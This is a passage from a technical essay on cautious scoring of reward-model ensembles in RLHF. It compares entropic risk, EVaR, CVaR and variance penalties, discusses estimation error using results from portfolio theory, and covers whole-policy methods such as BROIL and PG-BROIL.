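| Up to the fifth | 0.53 | 1.13 |
| Up to the sixth | 3.06 | 3.66 |
| Exact entropic risk | 2.22 | 0.58 |

Adding the third term puts B and C in the right order but overshoots both scores. Adding the fifth reverses the order, and with the sixth both responses score above their own mean, which should never happen under a cautious rule. Further terms don't help, because for these two responses the series converges only when τ is above about 1.46. At τ = 2 the third-order scores are 2.5 and 1.5, reasonably close to the exact 2.41 and 1.65. Extra moments therefore help only when the spread of ratings is small enough relative to τ.

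The exact score is also easy to compute, since an ensemble of five needs five exponentials and a logarithm. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance formula as the default for small ensembles, because a handful of models gives poor estimates of the higher moments. Those poor estimates are a reason to distrust the exact score's precision, but they don't justify ranking B below A.

### Setting τ equal to the KL coefficient

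Hahami and colleagues set τ = β "for simplicity", which gives λ = 1/(2β), although β constrains the policy and τ constrains the adversary. They also allow τ = cβ, with c chosen to reflect the desired degree of pessimism.

If model i alone supplied the reward, the best policy would multiply each response's reference probability by wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/β) before rescaling. With the mean reward, the multiplier is the geometric mean of the wᵢ, and with the entropic score at τ = β, it is their harmonic mean. The harmonic mean is lower and depends mostly on the smallest wᵢ.

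One good reason to make τ proportional to β is that doubling every reward leaves the policy unchanged only if both coefficients double too. But this applies to any fixed ratio c, so it is not a reason to choose c = 1.

Setting τ equal to β can also imply extreme caution. If β is 0.1, λ is 5, ten times the value that worked best for Coste and colleagues in best-of-n sampling. An engineer who lowers β because the reference policy is poor would also penalize disagreement among the reward models more heavily, even though the models are no less reliable. A policy with more freedom will find stranger responses, which could justify the extra caution, but a good ensemble should already disagree more about those responses. Best-of-n sampling has no β, so the proposal doesn't determine τ there.

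The KL penalty on the policy already provides some protection against reward errors. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that maximising reward minus this penalty is equivalent to playing against an adversary who changes the rewards directly. In the notation used here, this adversary lowers the reward of response y by

β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

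This adversary therefore lowers a response's reward by 0.69β if the policy has doubled its probability, and raises the reward of responses whose probability the policy has reduced. Each change depends only on how far the policy has moved. If the policy had doubled the probability of both A and C, this adversary would treat them alike, although the models agree about one and disagree about the other, whereas the entropic adversary reacts to the disagreement. An agent that uses both penalties is hedging against two different adversaries, and the mathematics doesn't require their coefficients to match.

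### Changing the scale of the rewards

Föllmer and Knispel, in *Convex Risk Measures*, recall a result by Bruno de Finetti that strongly supports entropic risk. Suppose a gamble's score is the sure reward that an expected-utility maximiser would accept in its place, and that adding a constant to every reward adds the same constant to the score. Then the score must be the mean, entropic risk, or a risk-seeking version of entropic risk. Preference comparisons leave the zero point of a reward arbitrary, so anyone who wants to keep expected utility and be cautious has little choice but to use entropic risk.

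Changing the scale of the rewards can change how entropic risk ranks the options. At τ = 1, it ranks B first, A second and C last. If we divide all fifteen ratings by four and leave τ at 1, B scores 0.65, C 0.60 and A 0.50, so A and C change places. B stays ahead of A on any scale, as monotonicity requires. Dividing τ by four as well would restore the original order, so a value of τ can be interpreted only relative to the reward scale it was chosen for. Entropic risk is convex, but this dependence on scale means it is not coherent.

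### Heavy lower tails

The formula averages exp(−r/τ), which grows very quickly as r falls. If very low rewards are not rare enough, the average is infinite and the score is minus infinity. Sadana, Delage and Georghiou (2024), in *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization*, give an example from insurance, where losses follow a gamma distribution with a mean of 2.4. Treated as negative rewards, these losses have a score of

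10τ log(1 − 0.24/τ).

The score is −2.74 at τ = 1, −4.83 at τ = 0.3 and −8.05 at τ = 0.25, and it reaches minus infinity at τ = 0.24. The gamma distribution's tail shrinks exponentially, so a large enough τ keeps the score finite. For tails that shrink more slowly, such as power-law tails, no τ is large enough. All responses with such tails tie at minus infinity, even if some are otherwise better than others.

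Heavy tails can arise from ordinary assumptions. If the reward is normal but its variance is uncertain, a standard Bayesian calculation gives it a Student t distribution, which has power-law tails. An ensemble's score stays finite because it has a finite number of ratings, but the score then depends heavily on whether one of the models gives a very low rating. For heavy-tailed rewards, Hahami and colleagues suggest quantile-based measures such as CVaR, which needs only a finite mean.

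### Entropic value at risk

Amir Ahmadi-Javid introduced a coherent version of the measure in *Entropic Value-at-Risk* (2012). Entropic value at risk (EVaR) gives the adversary a budget instead of charging a price. At level α, the adversary may choose any beliefs whose KL divergence from the original ones is at most log(1/α). The score is the lowest expected reward over a fixed set of beliefs, so it is coherent. It can also be written as

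max over τ > 0 of { −τ log E[exp(−r/τ)] − τ log(1/α) }.

EVaR therefore chooses a separate τ for each response. If the rewards double, the best τ doubles and so does the score, which is how the measure regains positive homogeneity. For a normal reward, Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti (2017), in *Portfolio Optimization with Entropic Value-at-Risk*, give a formula that becomes, in terms of rewards,

μ − σ√(2 log(1/α)).

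This penalizes the standard deviation with a weight of 2.15 at α = 10%, compared with 1.755 for CVaR. EVaR is still connected to entropic risk. *Portfolio Construction with Gaussian Mixture Returns and Exponential Utility via Convex Optimization* (2022) points out that the portfolio with the best EVaR is also the best under exponential utility for some degree of risk aversion.

EVaR is never higher than CVaR at the same α, because any beliefs that satisfy CVaR's cap on each model's probability are also within EVaR's budget. The difference is large for C.

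| α | CVaR, B | CVaR, C | EVaR, B | EVaR, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | −0.15 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.26 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 2.75 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.56 | 2.89 | 2.22 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Under EVaR, unlike CVaR, B stays ahead of C at every α below 1, because its entropic score is higher at every τ.

Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti prefer EVaR partly because, unlike CVaR, it responds to improvements in the better outcomes, as long as the worst possible outcome has a probability below α. Small ensembles often don't meet this condition. For example, four of the five models give B its lowest rating, so EVaR ties B with A at every α up to 0.8.

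Entropic risk and EVaR also differ when there are many independent rewards. Entropic risk adds up across them, so at τ = 1 the deduction from the mean is 0.78 for each independent response like B, whether there is one or 100. Föllmer and Knispel show that under EVaR the deduction per reward shrinks with the square root of the number of rewards. For 100 such responses at α = 5%, it is about half a point each.

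EVaR only partly solves the problem of heavy tails. In the insurance example, it can use a τ above 0.24, and its score at α = 5% is a finite −4.8. For power-law tails, every τ gives a score of minus infinity, so EVaR is also minus infinity.

Both measures ignore outcomes to which the original distribution gives zero probability, as *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) notes for EVaR. An adversary that can only reweight the five models can't introduce a reward lower than any of them predicts, however large its budget. If all five overrate a response for the same reason, neither measure will reveal the error. The paper develops an alternative based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move between outcomes.

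*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) already applies a budgeted adversary to RLHF. Like EVaR, it sets a KL budget and solves for the temperature. Its adversary reweights training losses across spans of text, so the method protects against uneven performance within the training data but not against disagreement between reward models.

### The optimistic formula

Reversing two signs gives a score that rewards uncertainty:

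τ log E[exp(r/τ)].

The risk-seeking entropic value is never below the mean, and for a normal reward it equals μ + σ²/(2τ). At τ = 1, A scores 2, B 5.42 and C 3.78. The one model that gives B a high reward hardly affected the cautious agent's score for B, but it determines B's score here.

Hahami and colleagues derive this formula from Bayesian inference. They shift the rewards so that the highest possible one is zero and treat exp(r/β) as the probability that a response is optimal. They then average that probability over the uncertain reward and use Bayes' rule to condition the policy on its response being optimal. The resulting policy uses the arithmetic mean of the factors wᵢ. A Bayesian argument can therefore favour uncertain responses, so caution has to be justified by concern about exploitation or error.

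Optimism makes sense when the agent can learn from its mistakes. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (O'Donoghue, 2018) uses the optimistic score to guide exploration. An agent that tries an overrated action soon discovers the error, and if an underexplored action turns out to be good, the agent can keep using it. O'Donoghue proves that the expected reward lost during learning grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. In this method, the derivation makes the policy's temperature equal to the τ in the score. No comparable result supports the pessimistic formula.

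In *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024) fit a reward function to human comparisons and add a term for how much reward the best policy could earn under it, net of the KL penalty. The term favours reward functions with a high achievable value when people will supply new comparisons during training, and its sign is flipped to favour those with a low one when the dataset is fixed. Adding a constant to every reward would raise the achievable value without changing the fit, so the method requires the average reward under a chosen policy to be zero.

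The choice between the formulas therefore depends on whether new evidence about the reward will arrive, and whether the agent can tolerate the mistakes made while collecting it. A training run that scores new responses with the same five reward models produces no new evidence about which model is right, so the case for optimism doesn't apply to it.

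## Estimation error and the choice of parameters

So far we have taken the fifteen ratings of A, B and C as given. Five other models, trained in the same way with different random seeds, would produce different ratings, so any mean, variance or worst case computed from an ensemble is an estimate. Investors have the same problem when they estimate future returns from past ones. Much of the criticism of mean-variance rules in finance is about the effects of optimising with such estimates as if they were exact.

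### Why optimisers magnify errors

Suppose 100 responses all have a true reward of 0, and five models rate each of them with independent errors whose standard deviation is 2. Averaging the five ratings cuts the standard deviation of the error to 0.89. But the highest of the 100 averages will typically be about 2.2, so an agent that picks that response will overestimate its reward by about 2.2. This happens even though each average is unbiased, because choosing the highest one favors responses whose errors happen to be large and positive.

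Michaud (1989), in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, called this tendency the major problem with mean-variance optimisation. The optimiser puts the most money into assets whose returns are overestimated or whose risks are underestimated, and the result can be worse than dividing the money equally. Michaud still thought the method better than many ad hoc ones, as long as investors adjust the inputs and constrain the portfolio sensibly.

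Best and Grauer (1991) found that a surprisingly small increase in one asset's mean return drove half the securities out of a portfolio, even when short positions were not allowed. Yet the portfolio's return hardly changed, because similar assets can replace one another. Investors therefore disagree about how much this instability matters. Kritzman (2006) dismissed talk of "error maximization" as hype, and Michaud (2019) replied in a comment on the paper. Choosing the wrong one of two nearly equal responses likewise does little harm, but choosing a response that is much worse than its score is dangerous.

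### Errors in means and errors in variances

Using ten stocks from the Dow Jones index, Chopra and Ziemba (1993) found that errors in the mean returns cost an investor more than ten times as much as comparable errors in the variances, and more than twenty times as much as comparable errors in the covariances.

A simulation in *Fragility of CVaR in portfolio optimization* (Lim, Shanthikumar and Vahn, 2009) shows a similar gap. In each of 50 runs, an investor chose a portfolio using 50 months of simulated returns on five stock indices, and the researchers calculated its true average loss in the worst 1% of months. For minimum-variance portfolios with an expected return of 0.4% a month, that loss ranged from 6.1% to 6.9% when the investor knew the true mean returns, and from 4.7% to 22.1% when the investor had to estimate the means too.

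For a small ensemble, the variance is a larger source of error than these results suggest. Hahami and colleagues give the relative error of a variance estimated from K normally distributed ratings as

√(2/(K − 1)),

which is 71% for five models. If the true variance is 4, one ensemble in twenty will estimate it below 0.7 and another one in twenty above 9.5. This formula is for the estimate that divides by K − 1. Dividing by K instead, as the variance penalty does, multiplies every estimate for five models by 0.8 and leaves the relative error unchanged.

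At λ = 0.5 and a true variance of 4, the error in the penalty has a standard deviation of 1.13, compared with 0.89 for the error in the mean. The penalty adds more noise than the mean whenever λσ exceeds about 0.8. Adding models reduces the error only slowly, since the relative error of the variance is still 47% with ten models and 20% with 51. In finance, *Sample vs. Population Mean-Variance Efficient Portfolios* concludes that ranking portfolios by mean and variance requires 50 to 100 observations to keep the error near 5%.

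However, these figures measure only how far five models deviate from the average of infinitely many models trained the same way, and that average may be far from the true reward. A flaw shared by all the models causes an error in the mean but does not show up in the variance. Errors in the mean are therefore the greater danger for reward models too.

### CVaR is fragile too

Replacing the variance with CVaR leaves the estimation problem in place, and in portfolios it often makes it worse. Lim and colleagues also compared portfolios that minimise estimated variance with those that minimise estimated CVaR, with no target for the expected return. They used normally distributed returns and two markets in which all the assets crash together in about 5% of months. The table gives the lowest and highest true average loss in the worst 1% of months, over 50 trials.

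| Returns | Months of data | Minimum variance | Minimum CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50 | 4.7–5.6% | 4.7–7.2% |
| Normal | 400 | 4.6–4.7% | 4.6–5.6% |
| Crashes with exponential tails | 50 | 23.0–23.9% | 22.0–111.2% |
| Crashes with power-law tails | 50 | 9.9–21.5% | 10.4–27.6% |
| Crashes with power-law tails | 200 | 9.7–17.6% | 10.1–14.0% |
| Crashes with power-law tails | 400 | 9.8–15.8% | 9.9–11.8% |

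With 50 months of data, the worst 1% is less than one observation, so the investor is minimising the loss in the single worst month. The investor also underestimates the risk. In the normal market, the minimum-CVaR portfolios appeared to have a CVaR loss of 1.7% to 3.8%, well below the true figures.

When returns are normal, the variance has an advantage because the sample means and covariances contain all the information in the data about the distribution, whereas estimating CVaR discards most of the observations. With power-law tails and at least 200 months of data, the minimum-CVaR portfolios varied less than the minimum-variance ones. Lim and colleagues still favour the variance in practice, arguing that investors rarely use data more than five years (60 months) old.

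Kondor, Pafka and Nagy, in *Noise sensitivity of portfolio selection under various risk measures*, studied the same problem with simulated portfolios of N independent, normally distributed assets observed T times. An investor who minimises the estimated variance ends up with a true standard deviation that is higher than the lowest possible one by a factor of

1/√(1 − N/T).

With three observations per asset, the portfolio is 22% riskier than it needs to be, and the error grows without limit as the number of observations falls towards one per asset. For the worst-case loss, this threshold is two observations per asset, and for CVaR it is more than two. Mean absolute deviation uses every observation, but it also needs more data than the variance. Simaan (1997) found the same in *Estimation Risk in Portfolio Selection*.

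*Portfolio Optimization under Expected Shortfall* (Caccioli, Kondor and Papp, 2015) calculates how much data CVaR requires. To keep the excess risk to 5%, an investor using CVaR at α = 0.025 needs 72 observations per asset, which for 100 stocks is almost 29 years of daily returns. The formula above gives about 11 observations per asset for the variance. A larger α reduces the requirement for CVaR to 33 at α = 0.1 and 26 at α = 0.3, still more than twice the figure for the variance.

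### When one option looks better in every observation

Coherent measures have a further problem in portfolios, which Kondor and Varga-Haszonits (2008), in *Feasibility of Portfolio Optimization under Coherent Risk Measures*, traced to the axioms themselves. Suppose portfolio U earned more than portfolio V in every observation, perhaps by luck. An investor can sell borrowed assets, which is called taking a short position, and so can hold V in a negative amount. Take any portfolio W and add a units of U and −a units of V. By superadditivity and positive homogeneity,

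S(W + a(U − V)) ≥ S(W) + a · S(U − V).

Since U − V made a profit in every observation, its score is positive. The total therefore rises without limit as a grows, and no best portfolio exists. The investor seems to have found unlimited profit without risk, but that profit may vanish in the next sample.

Such samples are common when data are scarce. Kondor, Pafka and Nagy derive the probability that a best portfolio exists under the worst-case score. With ten assets and twenty observations, about 32% of samples have no best portfolio. Kondor (2014), in *Estimation Error of Expected Shortfall*, attributes the problem to measures that depend only on losses, rather than to coherence in particular. These measures include a version of value at risk that fits a normal distribution to the data. Kondor proposes regularisation, which penalises extreme positions.

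A policy assigns each response a probability between 0 and 1, so it can't take short positions, such as a weight of 11 on B and −10 on A. The best achievable score is therefore always finite, and the theorem's most alarming consequence doesn't carry over to reward models.

The underlying mistake still occurs. Kondor and Varga-Haszonits point out that when short positions are banned, the best portfolio jumps from one limit to another as the sample changes. Similarly, a policy that only maximises its score puts all its probability on one response, and a different ensemble may favour another. If two responses are equally good and the models' errors are independent, all five models will still rank the same one higher one time in sixteen. Any monotone score then ranks that response at least as high as the other, and most rank it higher.

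The KL penalty softens these jumps, so it acts as regularisation. The policy's odds between two responses depend on exp(S/β), where S is now the difference between their scores. An error of 0.5 in that difference multiplies the odds by 1.6 at β = 1, but by 148 at β = 0.1. Lowering β therefore makes a policy more sensitive to estimation error under every criterion.

### Comparing the scores with five models

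With five models, a variance penalty is not the least noisy way to score a response, although the portfolio experiments may suggest that it is. The table shows how far each score falls below the true mean on average, and how much it varies from one five-model ensemble to another, when ratings are normally distributed across models with a standard deviation of 2.

| Score | Average deduction | Standard deviation of the score |
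|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0.89 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 1.68 | 1.08 |
| CVaR at 0.4 | 1.66 | 1.10 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | 1.60 | 1.44 |
| Worst-case score | 2.33 | 1.34 |

The three scores in the middle are about equally cautious, but the variance penalty is the noisiest because squaring the estimated standard deviation doubles its relative error, which is only 36% before squaring. This difference matters when an agent subtracts the penalty from the mean. It does not appear in portfolio experiments that minimise risk alone, because the portfolio with the lowest variance also has the lowest standard deviation. Subtracting a full standard deviation is slightly less noisy than CVaR, but it violates monotonicity for five models.

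With five models, CVaR at α = 0.2 uses only the lowest rating, so it is as noisy as the worst-case score. It is also less cautious than "worst 20%" suggests, because a sixth model interchangeable with the other five would have a one-in-six chance of giving a lower rating than any of them. An ensemble needs 19 models to reduce the chance of a lower rating from one more model to 5%.

The number of models acts as a parameter of the worst-case score. For normally distributed ratings, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten is 1.54 below. Adding models to reduce noise therefore also makes this score more cautious. The estimate of entropic risk also becomes more cautious as models are added. Hahami and colleagues show that a small ensemble's estimate is too high on average, and more so when σ is large relative to τ. A few models will usually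 miss the rare low ratings that most affect that score.

### Reward scale and constant offsets

Doubling all the rewards doubles their means but quadruples their variances, so λ must halve to keep the same trade-off, while τ must double and α stays the same. Retraining the reward models can change the scale of the rewards, because a new ensemble may fit the comparisons more sharply and produce larger gaps between responses. The product λs, where s is the typical standard deviation across models, has no units, so it is easier to carry over between ensembles than λ. If λ = 0.5 suited an ensemble with s = 2, the starting point for one with s = 4 should be λ = 0.25.

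A subtler problem is that the constant a reward model adds to its ratings can differ from prompt to prompt. Across the ten models that Banerjee and colleagues trained, the gap between two responses' scores, where the constants cancel, varied far less than the better response's raw score. The table gives the variances for all four of their prompt sets.

| Prompts | Raw score, mean variance | Gap, mean variance | Gap, median variance |
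|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 1.38 |
| Harder chat | 4.95 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The raw scores suggest that uncertainty is highest on safety and about the same elsewhere, but the gaps show that the models disagree most on chat and hardly at all on reasoning.

If the constants merely added the same amount to the variance of every response to a prompt, they would not change the ranking. But the variance of a sum also includes a covariance. Let c be a model's score for the worse response and d the gap between the two responses. The variance of the better response's score is then

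Var(c + d) = Var(c) + Var(d) + 2 Cov(c, d).

Both responses' penalties include Var(c), so only the other two terms affect their ranking. On reasoning prompts, with λ = 0.5, the real disagreement about the gap adds about 0.045 to the penalty, while the covariance term can raise or lower it by up to about 0.65. With ten models, a correlation of one third between c and d can easily arise by chance, and it would contribute about 0.22, five times as much as the real disagreement.

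The worst-case score is affected even more. When the constants differ by about two points and the gaps by only 0.3, the model with the lowest constant usually gives the lowest rating to every response. The worst-case score is then just that model's rating, and the other nine models have no influence on it.

Engineers can avoid both problems by subtracting, for each prompt, each model's average rating of the reference policy's responses from that model's ratings. Subtracting one average for the whole dataset would leave the prompt-specific constants in place. With the per-prompt average subtracted, the penalty measures uncertainty about whether a response improves on the reference policy, which is the comparison that matters during training.

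### Errors that all the models share

Suppose each model's rating is the true reward plus an error that all the models share and an error of its own. The models disagree only because of their own errors. If the shared error has a standard deviation of 2 and each model's own error has a standard deviation of 1, the error in the mean of five models has a standard deviation of 2.05. With 100 models, it is still 2.00. In both cases, estimating uncertainty from the spread of the ratings would give about 1 for a single model and much less for the average.

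Choosing a different criterion can't correct an error that all the models share. If they all overrate a response by s, every translation-invariant score rises by s. The ratings are the same as they would be if the response were better by s, so the two cases can't be distinguished by any formula that uses only the ratings.

Extra caution can make matters worse. Suppose all five models rate response X at 5 because of a shared flaw, although its true reward is 0. Response Y has a true reward of 5, and the models rate it 6, 6, 6, 6 and 3. Y has the higher plain mean, 5.4 to 5. But Y scores 4.68 under the variance penalty at λ = 0.5, 4.5 under CVaR at 0.4 and 3 under the worst-case score, while X scores 5 under all three and so ranks first. A policy trained to avoid disagreement will favour responses on which the models agree, including those on which they are all wrong. Hahami and colleagues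 cite a related finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that the worst-case score can do worse than the mean when the ensemble is small or its members are correlated.

Detecting shared errors requires information from outside the ensemble, such as new human judgements of the responses a policy has learned to produce. Engineers can also train the models on different data or start them from different language models. If that makes the models fail in different ways, some of the shared error becomes disagreement, which a cautious score can penalise.

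### Setting λ, α and τ

Each parameter has a practical meaning that suggests a starting value. For the variance penalty, an engineer can decide how much to subtract from the score for a typical disagreement between models. If a standard deviation of 2 should lower the score by half a point, λ is 0.5/4 = 0.125. CVaR averages the lowest αn ratings, so an α that covers only one model offers no protection against that model's mistakes. The entropic risk score can exceed the lowest rating by at most τ log n, so an engineer can choose an initial τ by setting that limit. With five models, a limit of 3 points requires τ = 1.86.

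Human comparisons can then test whether disagreement predicts lower quality. For pairs of responses from the optimised policy, fit

P(people prefer y to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[b(r̄ − r̄′) − c(σ² − σ′²)])),

where r̄ and σ² are the ensemble's mean and variance for y, and r̄′ and σ′² are those for y′. The ratio c/b estimates the λ at which the variance penalty best predicts people's choices. If c is close to zero, people like the disputed responses as much as their mean ratings suggest, and only an aversion to risk can justify a penalty. If c is clearly positive, disagreement is a sign that the mean is too high.

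A fitted λ also corrects for overconfident or underconfident ensembles, and Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely tuned λ may already do this in practice. They trace part of the miscalibration to training data that record 51% and 99% preferences as the same choice, and recommend keeping the annotators' degree of confidence. Their formula, λ = 1/(2β), does not allow this correction, so it depends on well-calibrated variances.

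Setting λ too high can do harm. In a simulated choice among 50 options, Banerjee and colleagues found that a policy using λ = 0.1 ended up worse than its starting point 17% of the time, about the same as with no penalty. With λ = 1, this happened 29% of the time. The right value depends on the reward scale and the ensemble, so engineers should try several values, including zero.

This test should use comparisons of responses from the optimised policies, since held-out comparisons from the original dataset provide little information about those policies. Engineers should also compare settings at the same KL divergence from the reference policy, because optimising a cautious score often changes the policy less, and a policy that has barely changed will look safe even if the score is poor.

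Tuning is an optimisation over noisy estimates, so it magnifies errors too. With 400 human comparisons per setting, a measured win rate has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. If ten settings are equally good, the highest scorer will typically appear almost 4 points better than average by chance. A separate set of comparisons, not used in the choice, gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen setting's win rate. For cases where data are too scarce to set some aside, Caccioli and colleagues mention cross-validation, which rotates the held-out portion, and the bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on random resamples of the data.

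The average win rate also doesn't fully test a rule meant to prevent bad outcomes. Two settings can have the same average while one produces many more responses that people judge clearly worse than the reference policy's. Engineers should count those failures separately. They will need more comparisons for this, because 400 prompts with a 2% failure rate yield only about eight failures.

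## Scoring single responses, whole policies or sequences of steps

So far the agent has mostly scored each response on its own and then compared the scores. It could instead compute a policy's expected reward under each reward function and apply the criterion once, to those averages. The choice between the two can matter as much as the choice of criterion.

### A hedge that separate scores miss

Suppose two reward functions are equally likely to be right, and an agent must choose among three actions.

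| Choice | Function 1 | Function 2 | Worst case | Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| a or b, with equal probability | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

An agent that scores the actions one by one chooses c under both criteria. Tossing a coin between a and b would earn 2 on average, half a point more than c, whichever reward function is right.

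This happens because the separate scores rest on incompatible beliefs. The worst-case score for action a assumes that Function 2 is right, while the score for action b assumes that Function 1 is. When the agent scores the whole policy, a single worst-case belief applies to everything the policy does. Under every concave score, which includes all the criteria compared earlier except the lower quantile, a policy therefore scores at least as high as its actions do on average.

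The coin toss protects the average reward but not individual users. Whichever reward function is right, about half the users receive an action worth 0, while c would give everyone 1.5. Scoring the whole policy assumes that the agent's own randomness is harmless, which is reasonable for the quality of summaries but much less so for medical advice.

A hedge also relies on each reward function being right or wrong as a whole. The even mix of B and C earns 3 under Model 5 only because that model's 7 for B offsets its −1 for C. If the 7 is an error and the −1 is accurate, B is worth 2 and the mix is worth only 0.5. Training could therefore produce a policy in which one overrated response hides the risk of another. Scoring each response separately prevents this offsetting.

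### CVaR over a posterior of reward functions

Brown and colleagues' method, BROIL, scores whole policies. It searches for the policy whose return has the best mixture of mean and CVaR across the posterior distribution over reward functions inferred from demonstrations.

The method describes a policy by its occupancies. The occupancy u(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The policy's return under reward function i is then

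vᵢ = Σ u(s, a) · rᵢ(s, a),

which is linear in u. The occupancies must also be consistent with the environment: the total for each state equals the probability of starting there plus the discounted flow into it. Subject to those constraints, the method chooses u and a target z to maximise

w · Σ pᵢvᵢ + (1 − w) · [z − (1/α) · Σ pᵢ(z − vᵢ)⁺],

where pᵢ is the posterior probability of reward function i and w is the share on the mean. The part in square brackets is the usual formula for CVaR. The whole problem is a linear programme, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. Dividing each occupancy by the total for its state gives the probability of each action, so the solution can be a random mixture. With w = 0 and α at most 0.5, the programme finds the coin toss between a and b. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

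In their first experiment, a factory machine ages through four stages, and at each stage the agent either replaces parts or does nothing. Doing nothing costs little on average, but its possible costs become more extreme as the machine ages. The researchers sampled 2,000 reward functions and set α to 0.01. With all the weight on the mean, the policy never replaced anything. With all the weight on CVaR, it sometimes replaced parts in the second and third stages and always did in the fourth. Intermediate weights improved CVaR substantially while lowering expected return only a little.

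In the second experiment, an agent had to cross a grid of white and red cells whose costs it did not know. It saw one demonstration, which kept to white cells and did not cover the whole grid. The researchers again drew 2,000 reward functions, this time with α = 0.05. They compared BROIL with a worst-case method called LPAL and with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which ignores risk. Both of these methods try to match how often the demonstrator visited each kind of cell, and they produced erratic paths. One version of BROIL achieved a higher mean and CVaR than either. However, the researchers judged every policy by the posterior that BROIL optimises, so the result gives little evidence of performance under the true reward.

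### A demonstrator as the baseline

That version of BROIL scores a policy by its return minus the demonstrator's return under the same reward function, a difference Brown and colleagues call baseline regret. The subtraction removes any constant that a reward function adds to every step, provided the policy and the demonstrator take the same number of steps. Adding 5 to all of Model 5's ratings changed the worst-case ranking earlier, but it has no effect when ratings are measured against a baseline response.

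The subtraction also changes what counts as risky. The table gives each response's worst-case score after subtracting each model's rating of the baseline.

| Baseline | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| A | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| B | −5 | 0 | −8 |
| C | −2 | −2 | 0 |

With C as the baseline, the worst-case agent chooses C, even though Model 5 rates it −1. There is no uncertainty about how the baseline compares with itself, so a cautious agent tends to copy it. In the grid experiment, the regret version with w = 0 avoided red cells, as the demonstrator had. The version without a baseline took a shortcut through a red cell, because white cells might carry a penalty too and a detour crosses more of them. A baseline is therefore a good choice when the demonstrator or reference policy is known to be acceptable. If that baseline has a serious fault, a cautious agent will tend to keep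 the fault.

### From linear programmes to policy gradients

The linear programme needs a list of all the states and a model of the environment. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, removed both requirements. Their algorithm, PG-BROIL, runs the current policy, scores every run under every reward function and averages the results to estimate each vᵢ. It then finds the target z and adjusts the policy to raise the returns, giving reward function i the weight

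pᵢ · [w + (1 − w)/α if vᵢ ≤ z, or w otherwise].

The reward functions under which the policy currently does badly have the most influence. The method needs more scoring than ordinary training, but no more runs.

In one test, a robot had to reach a goal with a grey region in the way. Crossing it was slightly beneficial on average, but there was a 5% chance that the region carried a penalty of 500. When w, the weight on the mean, was high, the robot went straight through. As w fell, it took longer detours. At w = 0, training became unstable, and the resulting policy had a lower mean and a lower CVaR than the one at w = 0.2.

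Other tests used a posterior inferred from a few human preferences between demonstrations. The most informative comparison is with Bayesian REX, which optimises the mean reward under the same posterior.

| Task | Measure | Mean reward | PG-BROIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting rubbish | Pieces collected | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| Collecting rubbish | Steps in the forbidden region | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Reaching with an arm | Steps at the target | 94.5 | 102.0 |
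| Reaching with an arm | Steps in the uncertain region | 13.5 | 1.7 |

The rubbish-collecting robot learned from three preferences. Its mean reward function gave about as much reward for staying in the white area as for picking up rubbish, so the agent had little reason to collect any. Many reward functions in the posterior penalised the white area, so a policy that also had to do well under those could not earn its reward by waiting there. In the Atari game Boxing, PG-BROIL averaged 23.9, and no other method scored above 1.7.

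These are early results on small problems. The rewards were combinations of two or three hand-picked features, two of the three tasks used only three random seeds, and for rubbish collecting and Boxing the researchers reported results for the best w they tried. The experiments support adding CVaR to the mean when demonstrations are ambiguous, but they did not test a variance penalty. They also did not test step-by-step scoring, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from scoring the whole policy.

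### Whole-policy scores for language models

Later work brought whole-policy caution to RLHF. Zhang and colleagues, whose confidence bound widens for responses unlike the training data, let an adversary choose one set of last-layer weights for the reward model and apply it to everything the policy writes. The penalty becomes

b · √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g),

where g is the average vector of the policy's responses minus the average vector of a set of reference responses. The reference responses act as a baseline, like the demonstrator in BROIL. If two responses depend on an uncertain feature in opposite directions, they cancel in g and cost nothing, whereas a penalty on each response would charge for both. Zhang and colleagues prove that their objective is less conservative than penalising each response.

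The whole-policy method was tested on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 and human judges. It won 36% of dialogue comparisons and lost 24.5% against a single-response penalty that used the same uncertainty estimate. On summaries it won 67% and lost 30%. The full method also beat a version without reference responses by 74% to 17% on summaries, so part of its advantage comes from those responses. The published results don't directly compare that reduced version with the single-response penalty, so they can't separate the effect of whole-policy scoring from that of the reference responses.

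*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) likewise evaluates a policy pessimistically, and warns that too much pessimism leads the agent to exclude good policies. Scoring single responses remains common because the penalised score can simply replace the reward in any training algorithm. The entropic score that Hahami and colleagues proposed in 2026 still applies to one prompt and response at a time, so it can't detect hedges between responses.

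### Risk measured once and risk measured at every step

In a task with several steps, an agent can apply its criterion once to the total return (static risk) or at each step (dynamic risk). Static risk is closer to what people usually care about, but it can make an agent abandon its own plan.

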